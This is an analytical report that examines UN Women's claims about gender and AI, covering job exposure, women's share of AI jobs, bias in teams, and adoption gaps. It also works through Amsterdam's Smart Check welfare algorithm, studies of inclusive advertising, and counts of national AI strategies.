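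The ILO also expects AI to change most exposed jobs without eliminating them, because nearly all occupations include tasks that need a person. This is reassuring for gradients 1 to 3, but much less so for gradient 4, which the ILO defines as the jobs in which AI could do most of the tasks. These jobs employ a larger share of working women than of working men. An employer with ten payroll clerks might keep six to check the AI's work and cut the other four jobs. Those who stay may also have fewer responsibilities, stagnant pay, a heavier workload or closer monitoring, all of which the ILO lists as risks.

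There is little evidence on how many jobs women and men have lost to AI. Zahidi's comment about roles that AI is disrupting concerned the types of jobs affected, not the number of women out of work. In Australia, ministers responded to a 2026 report on AI and employment by suggesting that displacement was not as bad as some had expected. Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate* objected that the report's data ended in February 2026, before what it considers the most transformative period for generative AI so far. That is a fair reason to doubt the ministers' reassurance, but it isn't evidence that women have lost jobs since then.

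Better evidence would come from comparing employment over time in occupations more and less exposed to AI, separately for women and men. A fall in the number of secretaries would not by itself show AI's effect, because employers were cutting secretarial jobs long before generative AI. The comparison would also have to include hiring, since a company that stops replacing clerks who leave can shrink a department without dismissing anyone.

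The figures support UN Women's claim that a larger share of employed women than of employed men hold the jobs AI could most easily automate. Its prediction that women will suffer most is plausible for richer countries, but the figures are not enough to confirm it.

### How many AI workers are women?

In its June call, UN Women said women made up 30 per cent of the AI workforce. In September, when it launched a hub for digital technology and AI, it said men held nearly eight in ten AI jobs and almost nine in ten senior positions, according to Down To Earth's *UN Women launches AI hub to put gender equality at centre*. That leaves women with a little over 20 per cent of the jobs. The workforce did not change that much in three months, so the figures almost certainly come from different counts.

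The 30 per cent figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2023*, which UN Women credited in its 2024 explainer but not in the call. The Forum used 2022 LinkedIn data on AI workers in every industry. Women's share ranged from 22 per cent in manufacturing to 40 per cent in education, and was 25 per cent in technology, information and media. Readers of the call would probably think of the companies that build chatbots, for which 30 per cent is too high.

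The source of the September figures is less certain, but they closely match *AI's Missing Link* (2024) by Interface, a European think tank. Interface found that women made up 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide and held less than 14 per cent of senior executive roles. From data on 659 million people that the company Revelio Labs had gathered from public professional profiles, job advertisements and other sources, it picked out nearly 1.6 million whose skills and job titles fitted its definition of AI talent. Revelio guessed each person's gender from their first name. In its European figures, Interface counted a person as a woman if the name was more than 50 per cent likely to be female, and left out the 2.1 per cent with no estimate.

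Smith and Rustagi's 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review also put women's share at 22 per cent, but of "professionals in AI and data science fields". Their figure may come from an earlier World Economic Forum analysis of LinkedIn data, which also found 22 per cent, according to CXOToday's *Shocking gender gap exists in AI sector, shows WEF report*.

The ILO reports that women's share of AI jobs rose from about 26 per cent in 2016 to about 30 per cent in 2022. The 2021 figure of 22 per cent is lower than the ILO's figure for 2016, so it must use a different definition. The eight-point difference between the 2021 and 2023 figures therefore doesn't show how much women's share rose.

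LinkedIn published newer, more detailed data in August 2026. Women held 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). LinkedIn counts a business as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are related to AI, as The Persistent explains. In the United States, women were 26 per cent of people hired into AI jobs in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other jobs.

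| Who is counted | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Professionals in AI and data science, quoted in 2021 (SSIR) | 22% |
| AI workers in all industries, 2022 (World Economic Forum) | 30% |
| People with AI skills and job titles, 2024 (Interface) | 22% |
| AI roles at AI companies, 2026 (LinkedIn) | 27% |
| AI roles at other companies, 2026 (LinkedIn) | 31% |
| AI engineering roles, 2026 (LinkedIn) | 20% |

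All these counts rely on online profiles, so they largely miss people who do not have one. But in all of them women hold between a fifth and a third of AI jobs, so UN Women's point about under-representation holds whichever count is best. The share varies by country. Interface found that women were more than 40 per cent of AI professionals in Latvia and Finland, but only 20.3 per cent in Germany and 22.4 per cent in Sweden, which does well on most measures of gender equality.

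The claim that men hold "almost nine in ten senior positions" is accurate for the most senior executive posts but too strong for the leadership roles below them. *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that women have 13 per cent of the most senior executive posts at AI companies in the 27 countries LinkedIn studied. Women hold 20 per cent of "Head of AI" roles and 26 per cent of "Director of AI" roles, and The Persistent puts their share of all leadership roles involving AI at 31 per cent.

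Pay follows a similar pattern. AI jobs advertised in the United States typically offer about $177,000 a year, compared with roughly $80,000 for other jobs, according to CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom*. One of the best-paid AI jobs is "member of technical staff", a research and engineering role at AI labs with a median advertised salary of $223,000. Men got 82 per cent of these jobs in 2025. For data annotators, who label the examples that AI systems learn from, the median is $51,000, and about half of them are women, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). An AI company could therefore raise its share of women by hiring more annotators, without giving women more influence over its products or much more money.

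Axios also notes that AI jobs are a very small part of the labour market. Equal hiring in the AI industry would help the women who got those jobs, but do almost nothing for the far larger number of women in clerical work.

### Would more women on the team make AI less biased?

UN Women argues that the people who design AI systems do not represent those who use them, and that this makes their bias worse. Smith and Rustagi recommend more diverse teams, citing a study that they say found diverse groups are better at reducing bias in algorithms.

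They probably mean *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), an experiment by Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues that tested the idea directly. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics performance. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data, and others stronger incentives, a reminder about bias or technical advice on avoiding it. They then compared the predictions with the real mathematics results of 20,000 people, and changed details about those people to see whether the predictions changed.

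Most of the bias came from the training data. Programs written by women were no less biased than those written by men, and the same was true of engineers from minority groups. Engineers who scored low on a psychological test of bias about gender and careers did no better. About a third of the improvement from better data came about because the engineers who had it also worked harder.

The experiment does offer some support for mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging the predictions of programs from different groups gave better results. A little arithmetic shows why. If two programs have errors of the same typical size, with a variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is r, the error of their average has a variance of:

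(1 + r) ÷ 2

Suppose, using invented correlations, that r is 0.8 for two programs written by men and 0.4 for one written by a man and one by a woman. The variance is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second, because more of the second pair's errors cancel out. The benefit comes from the difference between the programmers, so a team made up only of women would not have it.

This is one experiment with one task, and the engineers worked alone. Real teams argue about what to build, which data to collect and whether a product is ready, and a woman might raise a problem at any of those points that nobody else had noticed. Interface argues that more women in AI "won't automatically fix existing biased data sets", but that diverse teams are more likely to notice gaps and push for better data over time. The history of face analysis fits that argument, since two women, Buolamwini and Gebru, showed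 how badly commercial tools did on darker-skinned women. But they tested the products from outside the companies, so their work supports independent audits at least as strongly as it supports changing who works there.

Women already do about half of data annotation work, but annotators usually follow instructions that somebody else wrote, so headcounts can overstate women's influence on AI systems. If having women on the team reduces bias at all, it probably does so when they have the authority to change the data or delay a release.

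For a company that wants a less biased product soon, the evidence favours better data and testing over changes in hiring. But there are other reasons for equal representation, which would hold even if women wrote equally biased code. Some AI jobs pay very well, and women who have the skills should have the same chance of getting them. Companies complain of a shortage of AI specialists while recruiting mostly from half the population. There is also a democratic argument that women should have a say in a technology that affects everyone.

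### Do women use AI less than men?

Women have been slower than men to take up generative AI, and some of the gap remains at work. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* that women are 22 per cent less likely than men to use AI regularly in their jobs. If 50 per cent of men were regular users, 39 per cent of women would be.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that men were more likely than women in the same broad occupation to use generative AI, so the different jobs they do don't fully explain the gap in use. The ILO index scores what AI can do in an occupation, regardless of whether workers use it, so women can hold more of the jobs in which AI could do most of the work and still be less likely to use it.

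*When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, gives several reasons for the gap in AI use between women and men. Women tend to rate their own ability with AI lower and see more risk in using it, and care work at home leaves them less time to learn. Others also judge women who use AI to be less competent. Training could help with confidence, and employers could provide it during working hours. Training would not help a woman whose manager thinks less of her for using AI, and she may have good reason to avoid it or keep quiet about it. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect women underreporting their use, at least where the figures come from surveys.

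The gap has probably narrowed a lot. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites newer research that found much smaller differences by late 2025, and suggests that women may have started later. The largest body of usage data also shows a narrower gap. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the economist David Deming sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. About 80 per cent of active users had masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's release, but by June 2025 only 48 per cent did. These data cover only one product and include people asking for recipes or help with homework, so they do not contradict Burleigh's figure for regular use at work.

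If women have largely caught up with men in using AI privately but not at work, the remaining gap has more to do with workplaces than with women's interest in the technology. Employers decide who gets a paid account, who gets training, and whether using AI helps or hurts someone's chances of promotion.

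## What would a developer or a government agency have to do at each stage?

UN Women did not say what anyone should do at each stage of the AI lifecycle, but tools for most of the work already exist. These tools are better at finding gender bias than at removing it. Amsterdam's city government used many of them on a welfare system called Smart Check, but dropped it in 2023 after it wrongly flagged women more often than men in a live trial.

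| Stage | Who does the work | Tool | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The agency, with affected women | Gender impact assessment | A judgement of who could be harmed, and changes to the plan |
| Data | Whoever assembles the data | Datasheet | A record of the data's origin, gaps and labels |
| Training | The developer | Choice of inputs, reweighting | A model, with reasons for each choice |
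| Testing | The developer, then an outside auditor | Tests by group, model card | Error rates for each group |
| Release | A named manager or official | Limits set in advance | A decision to release, fix or stop |
| Purchase | The buyer | Contract terms | Rights to test results, audits and notice of changes |
| Use | The agency | Monitoring by group | Regular results, and a warning when they pass a limit |
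| Complaints | The agency and an independent body | Explanation and appeal | Corrected decisions, and a count of complaints by gender |

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. The city wanted Smart Check to take over that first screening. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information and flagged any score above 0.56. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the tests behind it. The record is unusually good because the city gave the journalists its code, several versions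 of the model and results for different groups.

### Deciding what to build

In a gender impact assessment, the assessor states what a system is for, finds out how women's and men's situations differ in that area, works out what each group would gain or lose, and proposes changes. The European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, recommends roughly these steps for laws and policies, and they can easily be applied to AI. The assessor can also conclude that the system should not be built.

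Much of this needs no data. For example, one of Smart Check's 15 inputs was the number of addresses an applicant had on file. A woman who has left a violent partner may have moved several times in a year, so an assessor would ask whether the model treats frequent moves as suspicious. Rotterdam stopped using its own welfare-fraud algorithm in 2023 after journalists exposed biases that fell hardest on migrant mothers in poor areas. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have spotted these biases before launch by examining the algorithm's categories and the history of Dutch welfare. This is the best argument for doing the assessment early, although a bias is easier to find once somebody has reported it.

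*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms, lists three assessments, on data protection, human rights and AI, as well as an ethics guide. None was specifically about gender. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval.

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the 1970s. After the Council's comments, the city cut the number of inputs and removed age. The city continued even after March 2022, when the Council asked it to stop altogether because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and the Council considered the algorithm disproportionate.

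Fontes and Jansen (2025) argue in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* that public participation in city AI systems lets people deliberate on values and trade-offs. In this case participation improved the design, but the Council had no power over the main decision. An agency that consults affected women should settle beforehand what happens if they say no. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, a question that testing at a later stage would not have raised.

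### Data and training

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet is a standard set of questions about a dataset, such as why it was collected, who is in it, where its labels came from and what it should not be used for. The people who assembled the data write the answers, and anyone who later trains a model on the data can read them.

A datasheet for Smart Check would have recorded two serious problems. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. With a datasheet, whoever set the threshold for flagging people could have taken both problems into account, although the datasheet would not have fixed them.

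The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could understand. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The first version, which the city ran in May 2022, was still 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some files count for more than others. In a common version of the method, the developer multiplies each labelled file by the overall share of files with that label, divided by the share in the person's own group. Suppose that 51 per cent of all files are "investigation-worthy", but 60 per cent of those for non-Western applicants and 45 per cent of those for Western applicants. The weights for these files are:

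non-Western: 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85

Western: 0.51 ÷ 0.45 = 1.13

Files without the label get the opposite adjustment. Both groups then have a weighted share of 51 per cent, so the model can no longer learn from the totals that one group makes more errors. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions. The city had chosen to measure fairness by the share of people wrongly flagged, and in its tests that share became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants.

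The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. The model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and this got worse. De Zwart warned in a letter that the model could treat migrants fairly as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. The results the city later shared with Lighthouse Reports covered gender, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they could not show whether de Zwart was right.

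### Overcorrection

A correction can also go too far. The best-known case is from early 2024. Google had tuned the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, so that a request for footballers, for example, would not return only one type of person. The tuning also affected requests for historical figures, where a range could be inaccurate. Users got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and female popes. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that February, admitted that it had failed to account for cases that should not show a range, and restored the feature for paying users in August with a newer model.

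An uncorrected model isn't neutral either, although critics took Google's mistake as a reason to leave models alone. In 2023 the news site Rest of World tested another image generator, Midjourney, and 99 of its 100 pictures of "an Indian person" showed a man, according to Unstereotype Alliance's *The 3Cs Playbook* (2026). Google erred by applying one rule to every request. A developer can reduce the risk by deciding which requests call for varied pictures and testing the others just as carefully. Hiring tools need equally careful tests, because most recent models favour women and a test that looks only for bias against women would miss that.

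### Testing each group

Before using Smart Check on anyone, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the cases it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. These results gave the city a fair baseline for judging the model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

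Developers usually publish test results in a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. There is little evidence that model cards alone reduce bias, but some evidence that public audits do. In 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test of face analysis. The error rates of the three companies in the original test had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original test, got about 31 and 22.5 per cent of those faces wrong.

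Good tests need a lot of people. Suppose a system makes errors for 5 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. By convention, a tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,050

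That is manageable for women and men. But if a group makes up 1 per cent of users, such as women from a small ethnic minority, a random sample would have to include more than 100,000 people to contain 1,050 of them. A tester who compares the small group with everyone else, instead of with a group of equal size, needs roughly 500 to 650 people from it, but that still requires a random sample of at least 50,000. Recruiting directly from the group avoids the need for such a large sample, but the tester then has to know who belongs to the group, and volunteers may differ from ordinary users.

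These numbers also cast some doubt on Smart Check's final results. In the live trial of nearly 1,600 applications, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the rate for men was 15 per cent (an invented figure), the rate for women would have been 18.3 per cent, and the city would have needed about 2,000 applicants of each gender to detect that difference reliably, or fewer if the rates were higher. The gap may be real, but some of it could be chance, and the trial was too small to show much about migrant women.

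### What it costs to collect gender data

The main objection to recording people's gender for these tests is privacy. A file that links gender to welfare or hiring decisions can leak, which could be dangerous for some transgender people. Data protection law also limits who may see such records.

Amsterdam partly addressed this by keeping gender out of the model and using it only for testing, so neither caseworkers nor the algorithm needed it. The city could not legally give journalists individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and shared only the totals. Lighthouse suggests that others could audit public algorithms this way. However, the arrangement took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

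Gender data can also be wrong, especially when a company guesses gender from first names. Wrong labels make a real difference between groups look smaller. If 10 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are mislabelled, a system's true error rates of 8 and 5 per cent will appear as 7.7 and 5.3 per cent. The tester then needs about 1,650 people per group instead of 1,050 to detect the difference. Asking people directly avoids most of these mistakes and allows for answers other than "female" and "male", but some people will decline to answer. For many systems, the best compromise is probably to ask a sample of users, explain why, and store the answers separately.

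Correcting bias can make a system less accurate overall, as some developers object. But reweighting does not seem to have reduced Smart Check's accuracy much, since the system was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in Amsterdam's internal tests. That advantage disappeared in live use for other reasons.

### Release and monitoring

The city planned to judge the trial on whether Smart Check treated groups without bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. A stricter plan would also have set a limit in advance, for example that no group could be wrongly flagged over 10 per cent more often than another. Without a limit, a team that has spent years on a system will be tempted to decide afterwards that the gap is small enough. The elected city council had little say because officials told it about the project only in March 2023, the month they had planned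 to start the trial.

Lighthouse Reports says the trial ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry lists April to July. During the trial, Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the bias found in the first tests.

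The model probably flagged too many people because the city had trained it on files in which more than half the people were "investigation-worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. For example, a model might flag 80 per cent of the people who deserve investigation and 30 per cent of those who do not. Among 1,000 people of whom 500 deserve investigation, it would flag 400 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 deserved it, the same model would flag 56 correctly and 279 wrongly. Raising the threshold would have helped reduce the excess flags.

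The change in direction is harder to explain. Reweighting might explain the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the city had not reweighted for gender, so the result for women cannot simply be an overcorrection. According to Lighthouse, Smart Check had fully replaced screening by caseworkers, so it is also hard to know how they would have treated the same applicants. An agency can avoid this problem by sending a random tenth of cases through the old process during a trial.

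Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the trial in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The evidence from monitoring gave the city reasonable grounds to stop. But stopping did not necessarily help women, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women. The city has also postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model can apply the same mistake to every applicant in a city. Still, an agency that finds bias in its caseworkers should address it.

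The public record also needs monitoring. The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use. But the city still describes the model there as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases, although the trial had shown otherwise two years earlier.

### Complaints and redress

Anyone affected by a system needs to know that an organisation used it, what result it produced for them and who can change the decision. The organisation then has to correct that person's case and check whether others have the same problem. Counting complaints by gender adds little work to monitoring, but it misses people who do not know that a system flagged them or are afraid to complain.

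Smart Check could not refuse anyone's application. Under the city's plan, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city also planned to train and instruct staff not to rely too much on the score. These safeguards protect well against wrong refusals but less well against needless investigations, which can delay payments and cause distress even if they find nothing. The city's register entry gives an email address but no procedure for contesting a flag.

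In 1984 a Dutch woman named Albine Grumböck lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked for the social services secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She challenged the decision in court and won. A person flagged by a risk score has no such record to dispute, so she needs an explanation specific enough to argue with. In the later childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. The government resigned in 2021, long after many of those families had fallen into debt.

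### Buying a system, and general-purpose models

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it could examine the data and change the model. Most agencies buy their systems and have to get similar access through the contract. The contract should give the agency separate error rates for women and men, measured on people like its own users. It should also provide access for an independent auditor, notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to end the contract if results fall outside an agreed limit. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Amsterdam published standard contract terms for buying algorithms in 2020, and ISBA (2025), which represents British advertisers, found that its members were updating their contracts with advertising agencies to cover generative AI. There is little evidence yet on whether such terms reduce bias.

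General-purpose models make it harder to divide the work between developer and customer. The developer of a large language model cannot foresee whether a customer will use it to summarise care records, rank CVs or write adverts, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how the model will do on another. The customer knows the task but cannot see the training data, so it can't write a datasheet for the data or reweight it. Often a software company sits between the two and can do neither part of the work very well.

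It would be sensible for the developer to run general tests and the customer to test its own uses. The developer can publish results by gender for common uses, list known faults and keep old versions available long enough for customers to check a new one. The customer can take a few hundred of its own records, swap the gender in each and compare the answers, as Rickman did with care records from a London council. The customer doesn't need access to the training data for this test, but would have to repeat it after every update because a new version may behave differently. This is a lot of work for a small council, so councils that use the same product for the same task would do better to share the tests and their cost.

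### The playbook for marketers

Marketers who use a chatbot or image generator are customers of this kind. The free version of the Unstereotype Alliance's June 2026 playbook gives them three checklists: "Curate" for data, "Craft" for prompts and "Control" for human review. A chart in the playbook sorts uses of AI by how much they depict people and how visible the results are to the public. On this chart, drafting a brief is low-risk and creating characters for an advert is high-risk.

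The most useful advice is on review. Unstereotype Alliance tells marketers to check results at fixed points, use the same criteria each time and compare outputs in batches, because a pattern such as 20 male engineers in a row can't be seen in a single picture. The Alliance also recommends asking people with relevant experience. When Cadbury made a tool that placed customers in its old posters, it consulted an LGBTQ+ charity and staff from its parent company's diversity network.

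The data checklist is much weaker. One item is to ensure that the data behind the tool reflect a wide mix of people, which marketers can't do if the data belong to Google or OpenAI. Another refers to a questionnaire for suppliers, which is not among the free version's checklists. A further suggestion is to ask the tool about gaps in its own training data. A chatbot can't look through its training data, so it will give a plausible answer whether or not it is true. Asking a tool to assess its own output has a similar flaw, since AI judges can miss polite stereotypes.

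One example in the playbook compares headshots of nurses from two versions of Google's image generator. The Alliance attributes the improvement to more inclusive training data but cites no source. Google could also have changed the tuning, as it did before the trouble in 2024.

UN Women wrote that the playbook gives marketers "a way to catch bias before it ships". It probably catches some, but the Alliance reports no test of this. A simple test would be to give the checklists to a randomly chosen half of a group of marketing teams, then have people who don't know which teams had them rate the finished adverts. The playbook also leaves out the first decision of the lifecycle. The Alliance says the guidance doesn't cover whether or where to use AI in marketing, although one question under "Control" is whether using it for a task is right.

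### Do inclusive adverts sell more?

UN Women's commercial argument is based on one study, *Inclusion = Income* (2024). Felipe Thomaz and Andrew Stephen of Oxford University's Saïd Business School did the analysis and wrote the report with four UN Women staff. The data covered 392 brands owned by Bayer, Diageo, Mars, Mondelēz or Unilever, in 58 countries from 2020 to 2023. The companies supplied sales figures or let market research firms do so.

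For most brands, consumers judged how "inclusive" an advert was by rating, from 1 to 5, how far it gave a positive image of the female or male characters that set a good example for others. Mars instead used a measure from the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in the media. The researchers had scores for 5,956 campaigns from more than 880,000 viewers. They averaged these for each brand, country and year, and called an average of 4 or more "high". About 65 per cent of the averages were high.

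Campaigns with higher scores had a short-term sales lift 3.46 per cent greater, on average, than those with lower scores. Over the following one to two years, brands with high average scores had sales 16.26 per cent higher than brands with low ones. The statistical model allowed for differences between countries and between brands, and related sales to the previous year's adverts. Thomaz and colleagues found no significant differences between countries or types of product.

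This is a large dataset and a more careful analysis than a simple comparison of sales. Using the previous year's adverts makes it less likely that high sales caused the good scores. But the researchers don't describe randomly assigning adverts to places or viewers, so something else could have raised both sales and scores. A brand that hires a better agency, increases its budget or launches a popular product may get more likeable adverts and higher sales at the same time. People may also rate a brand's characters highly because they already like the brand. The score is also a problem because "a positive image" could partly measure how good the advert is.

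Mars's own figures have the same weakness. Women made up 39 per cent of the characters in its 58 adverts with poor or average sales results and 58 per cent in the 36 with the best results. Mars may simply have made its best adverts for products it advertises with more women.

The study therefore shows a correlation, but the cause is unsettled. UN Women wrote that the Alliance had "proved" a positive effect, and it had titled its press release two years earlier *New research proves that inclusive advertising boosts sales and brand value* (2024). Thomaz and colleagues write that the study "irrefutably demonstrates that inclusion equals income". Oxford's repository lists *Inclusion = income* as a report, not a journal article.

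An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could make two versions of an advert that differ only in how they portray people, show each in randomly chosen areas and compare sales. In somewhat similar research on attitudes, reported by Bocconi University, adverts that included disabled people consistently improved opinions of the brand and product across nine studies, including six major experiments with more than 2,300 participants. That makes an effect on sales more believable, but better opinions may not lead to purchases, and those adverts concerned disability, not gender.

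A company deciding whether to check its AI-made adverts can still take some reassurance from the study, which gives no sign that positive portrayals of women and men lose money. But the study does not support a forecast that a brand will gain 16 per cent by changing its adverts.

### Where the 88 and 51 per cent figures come from

UN Women wrote that 88 per cent of advertising and media agencies in the UK already use generative AI "in some form". The playbook credits this figure to the yearly census of the IPA, the British agencies' trade body. But according to IPA (2026), 88.3 per cent of agencies reported that AI was having a considerable impact on how they work, which is different from using generative AI. The IPA figure covers AI of every kind, and an agency could feel the impact because its clients or competitors use AI. Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount declines, finds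 IPA census* also explains that the census covers only IPA members, 201 of which took part.

The figure is nevertheless plausible for agencies. In the United States, nine in ten use generative AI, according to Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026). It would have been too high for advertisers, at least in July 2025, when 41 per cent of British advertisers in the ISBA survey were using generative AI for at least one purpose, up from 9 per cent in April 2024.

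The 51 per cent figure, for marketers who use human oversight to test AI-made material, is harder to judge. The Unstereotype Alliance, in announcing its *State of the Industry Report* (2026), credits it to a 2025 publication by the IAB, a digital advertising trade body. Neither the Alliance nor UN Women says how many marketers took part, where they worked or exactly what they were asked. The wording of the question could matter a good deal. In a different IAB survey that year, 33 per cent named mandatory human oversight of AI outputs as a solution, according to MediaPost's *IAB Benchmarks AI Adoption, Evolving Impact On Advertising*.

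If the 51 per cent figure is right, slightly more than half of marketers have people check the material, which does not fit UN Women's statement that these decisions happen "largely without human scrutiny". The figure also does not show what reviewers check for. They may look for a misspelt brand name or a hand with six fingers and not notice that all the nurses are women.

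## What do laws, national strategies and UN agreements already require?

In the European Union and the United States, an employer that discriminates against women in hiring breaks the law whether a manager or an AI tool makes the choice. Far fewer laws require developers to check for gender bias before anyone complains. National AI strategies and UN agreements often call for such checks, but nearly all of these documents are voluntary. UN Women calls the result a policy gap, based on a count of countries.

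### Where the 138-country figure comes from

UN Women reported that 24 of 138 countries referred to gender in a national AI strategy and 18 had substantive gender-responsive provisions, but it named no source. Global Government Forum credited a UN Women study from 2025, but the first two figures match an older index. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) assessed 138 countries and found that 24 had government frameworks on gender and AI. UN Women's sentence with all three figures was already on *AI & Gender Equality*, its page for Asia and the Pacific, by March 2026.

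The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the index. One researcher in each country answered 98 questions on each of 19 themes, and a second team checked the answers. The questions covered what was in place between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure was more than two years old when UN Women repeated it in June 2026. A country counted if it had any national law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline that dealt with gender and AI.

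UN Women presented this as a claim about strategies, which is misleading because only 39 per cent of the 138 countries, about 54, had a national AI strategy. The 17 per cent figure also counts the other 84. If all 24 frameworks were strategies, 44 per cent of the countries with a strategy addressed gender. The true share may have been lower, since some of the 24 may have been laws or guidelines. Most of the countries without a gender framework had no national AI strategy.

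The origin of the 18 is less certain, but it may come from a UNESCO study of gender and AI policy. According to GCED Clearinghouse, an education website, the study found that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and those that had were often "only scratching the surface". UN Women does not explain what makes a provision substantive, so nobody can check which six countries fell short.

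A newer count appeared in July 2026, a few weeks after the call. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found many more countries with something on gender:

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Countries assessed | 138 | 135 |
| Countries with a national AI strategy or policy | 39% | 54% |
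| Countries with a framework on gender and AI | 24 (17%) | 55 (41%) |

Much of the rise is probably real, because the researchers identified 29 countries that had newly taken up the subject. But the second edition also used different indicators. For online abuse, the researchers accepted general laws if there was evidence that they had been used in cases involving AI, so a country could count even if its AI strategy never mentioned women.

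Only 24 of the 55 countries showed any sign of putting their frameworks into practice. (This figure is unrelated to the 24 in UN Women's call.) Adams and colleagues describe gender as "structurally deprioritised", but it lags mainly on implementation, where its rate is 44 per cent compared with 55 per cent across all the index's topics. Frameworks on gender are about as common as the average, at 41 per cent compared with 42 per cent.

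"Implementation" can mean very different things. One example in the 2026 edition is SARA, a chatbot the Dominican Republic's government created for women and girls facing violence. It explains how to recognise abuse and connects users to shelters and legal help. SARA may well be useful, but it does not check whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

### Passing mentions and real provisions

In its October 2025 report, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) avoided the problem with the 138 countries by counting only governments that had an AI policy. According to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality* (2025), 14 Asian countries had published such policies as of 2023. Malaysia's and Pakistan's policies included explicit references, targets or initiatives on gender equality. Six others acknowledged gender without planning any action,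 and the remaining six had only general language against discrimination.

Eight of the 14 mentioned gender, but the ADB considered only two of them explicit. This is better evidence for UN Women's argument than UN Women's figure, because it separates governments that overlooked women from those that had not written a policy. The sample is small, though, and dates from the first edition of the index. The ADB wants gender audits and bias assessments for public AI systems, data broken down by sex, and funding and enforcement for governments' promises. It also wants governments to involve women's organisations in designing the rules, not only consult them afterwards.

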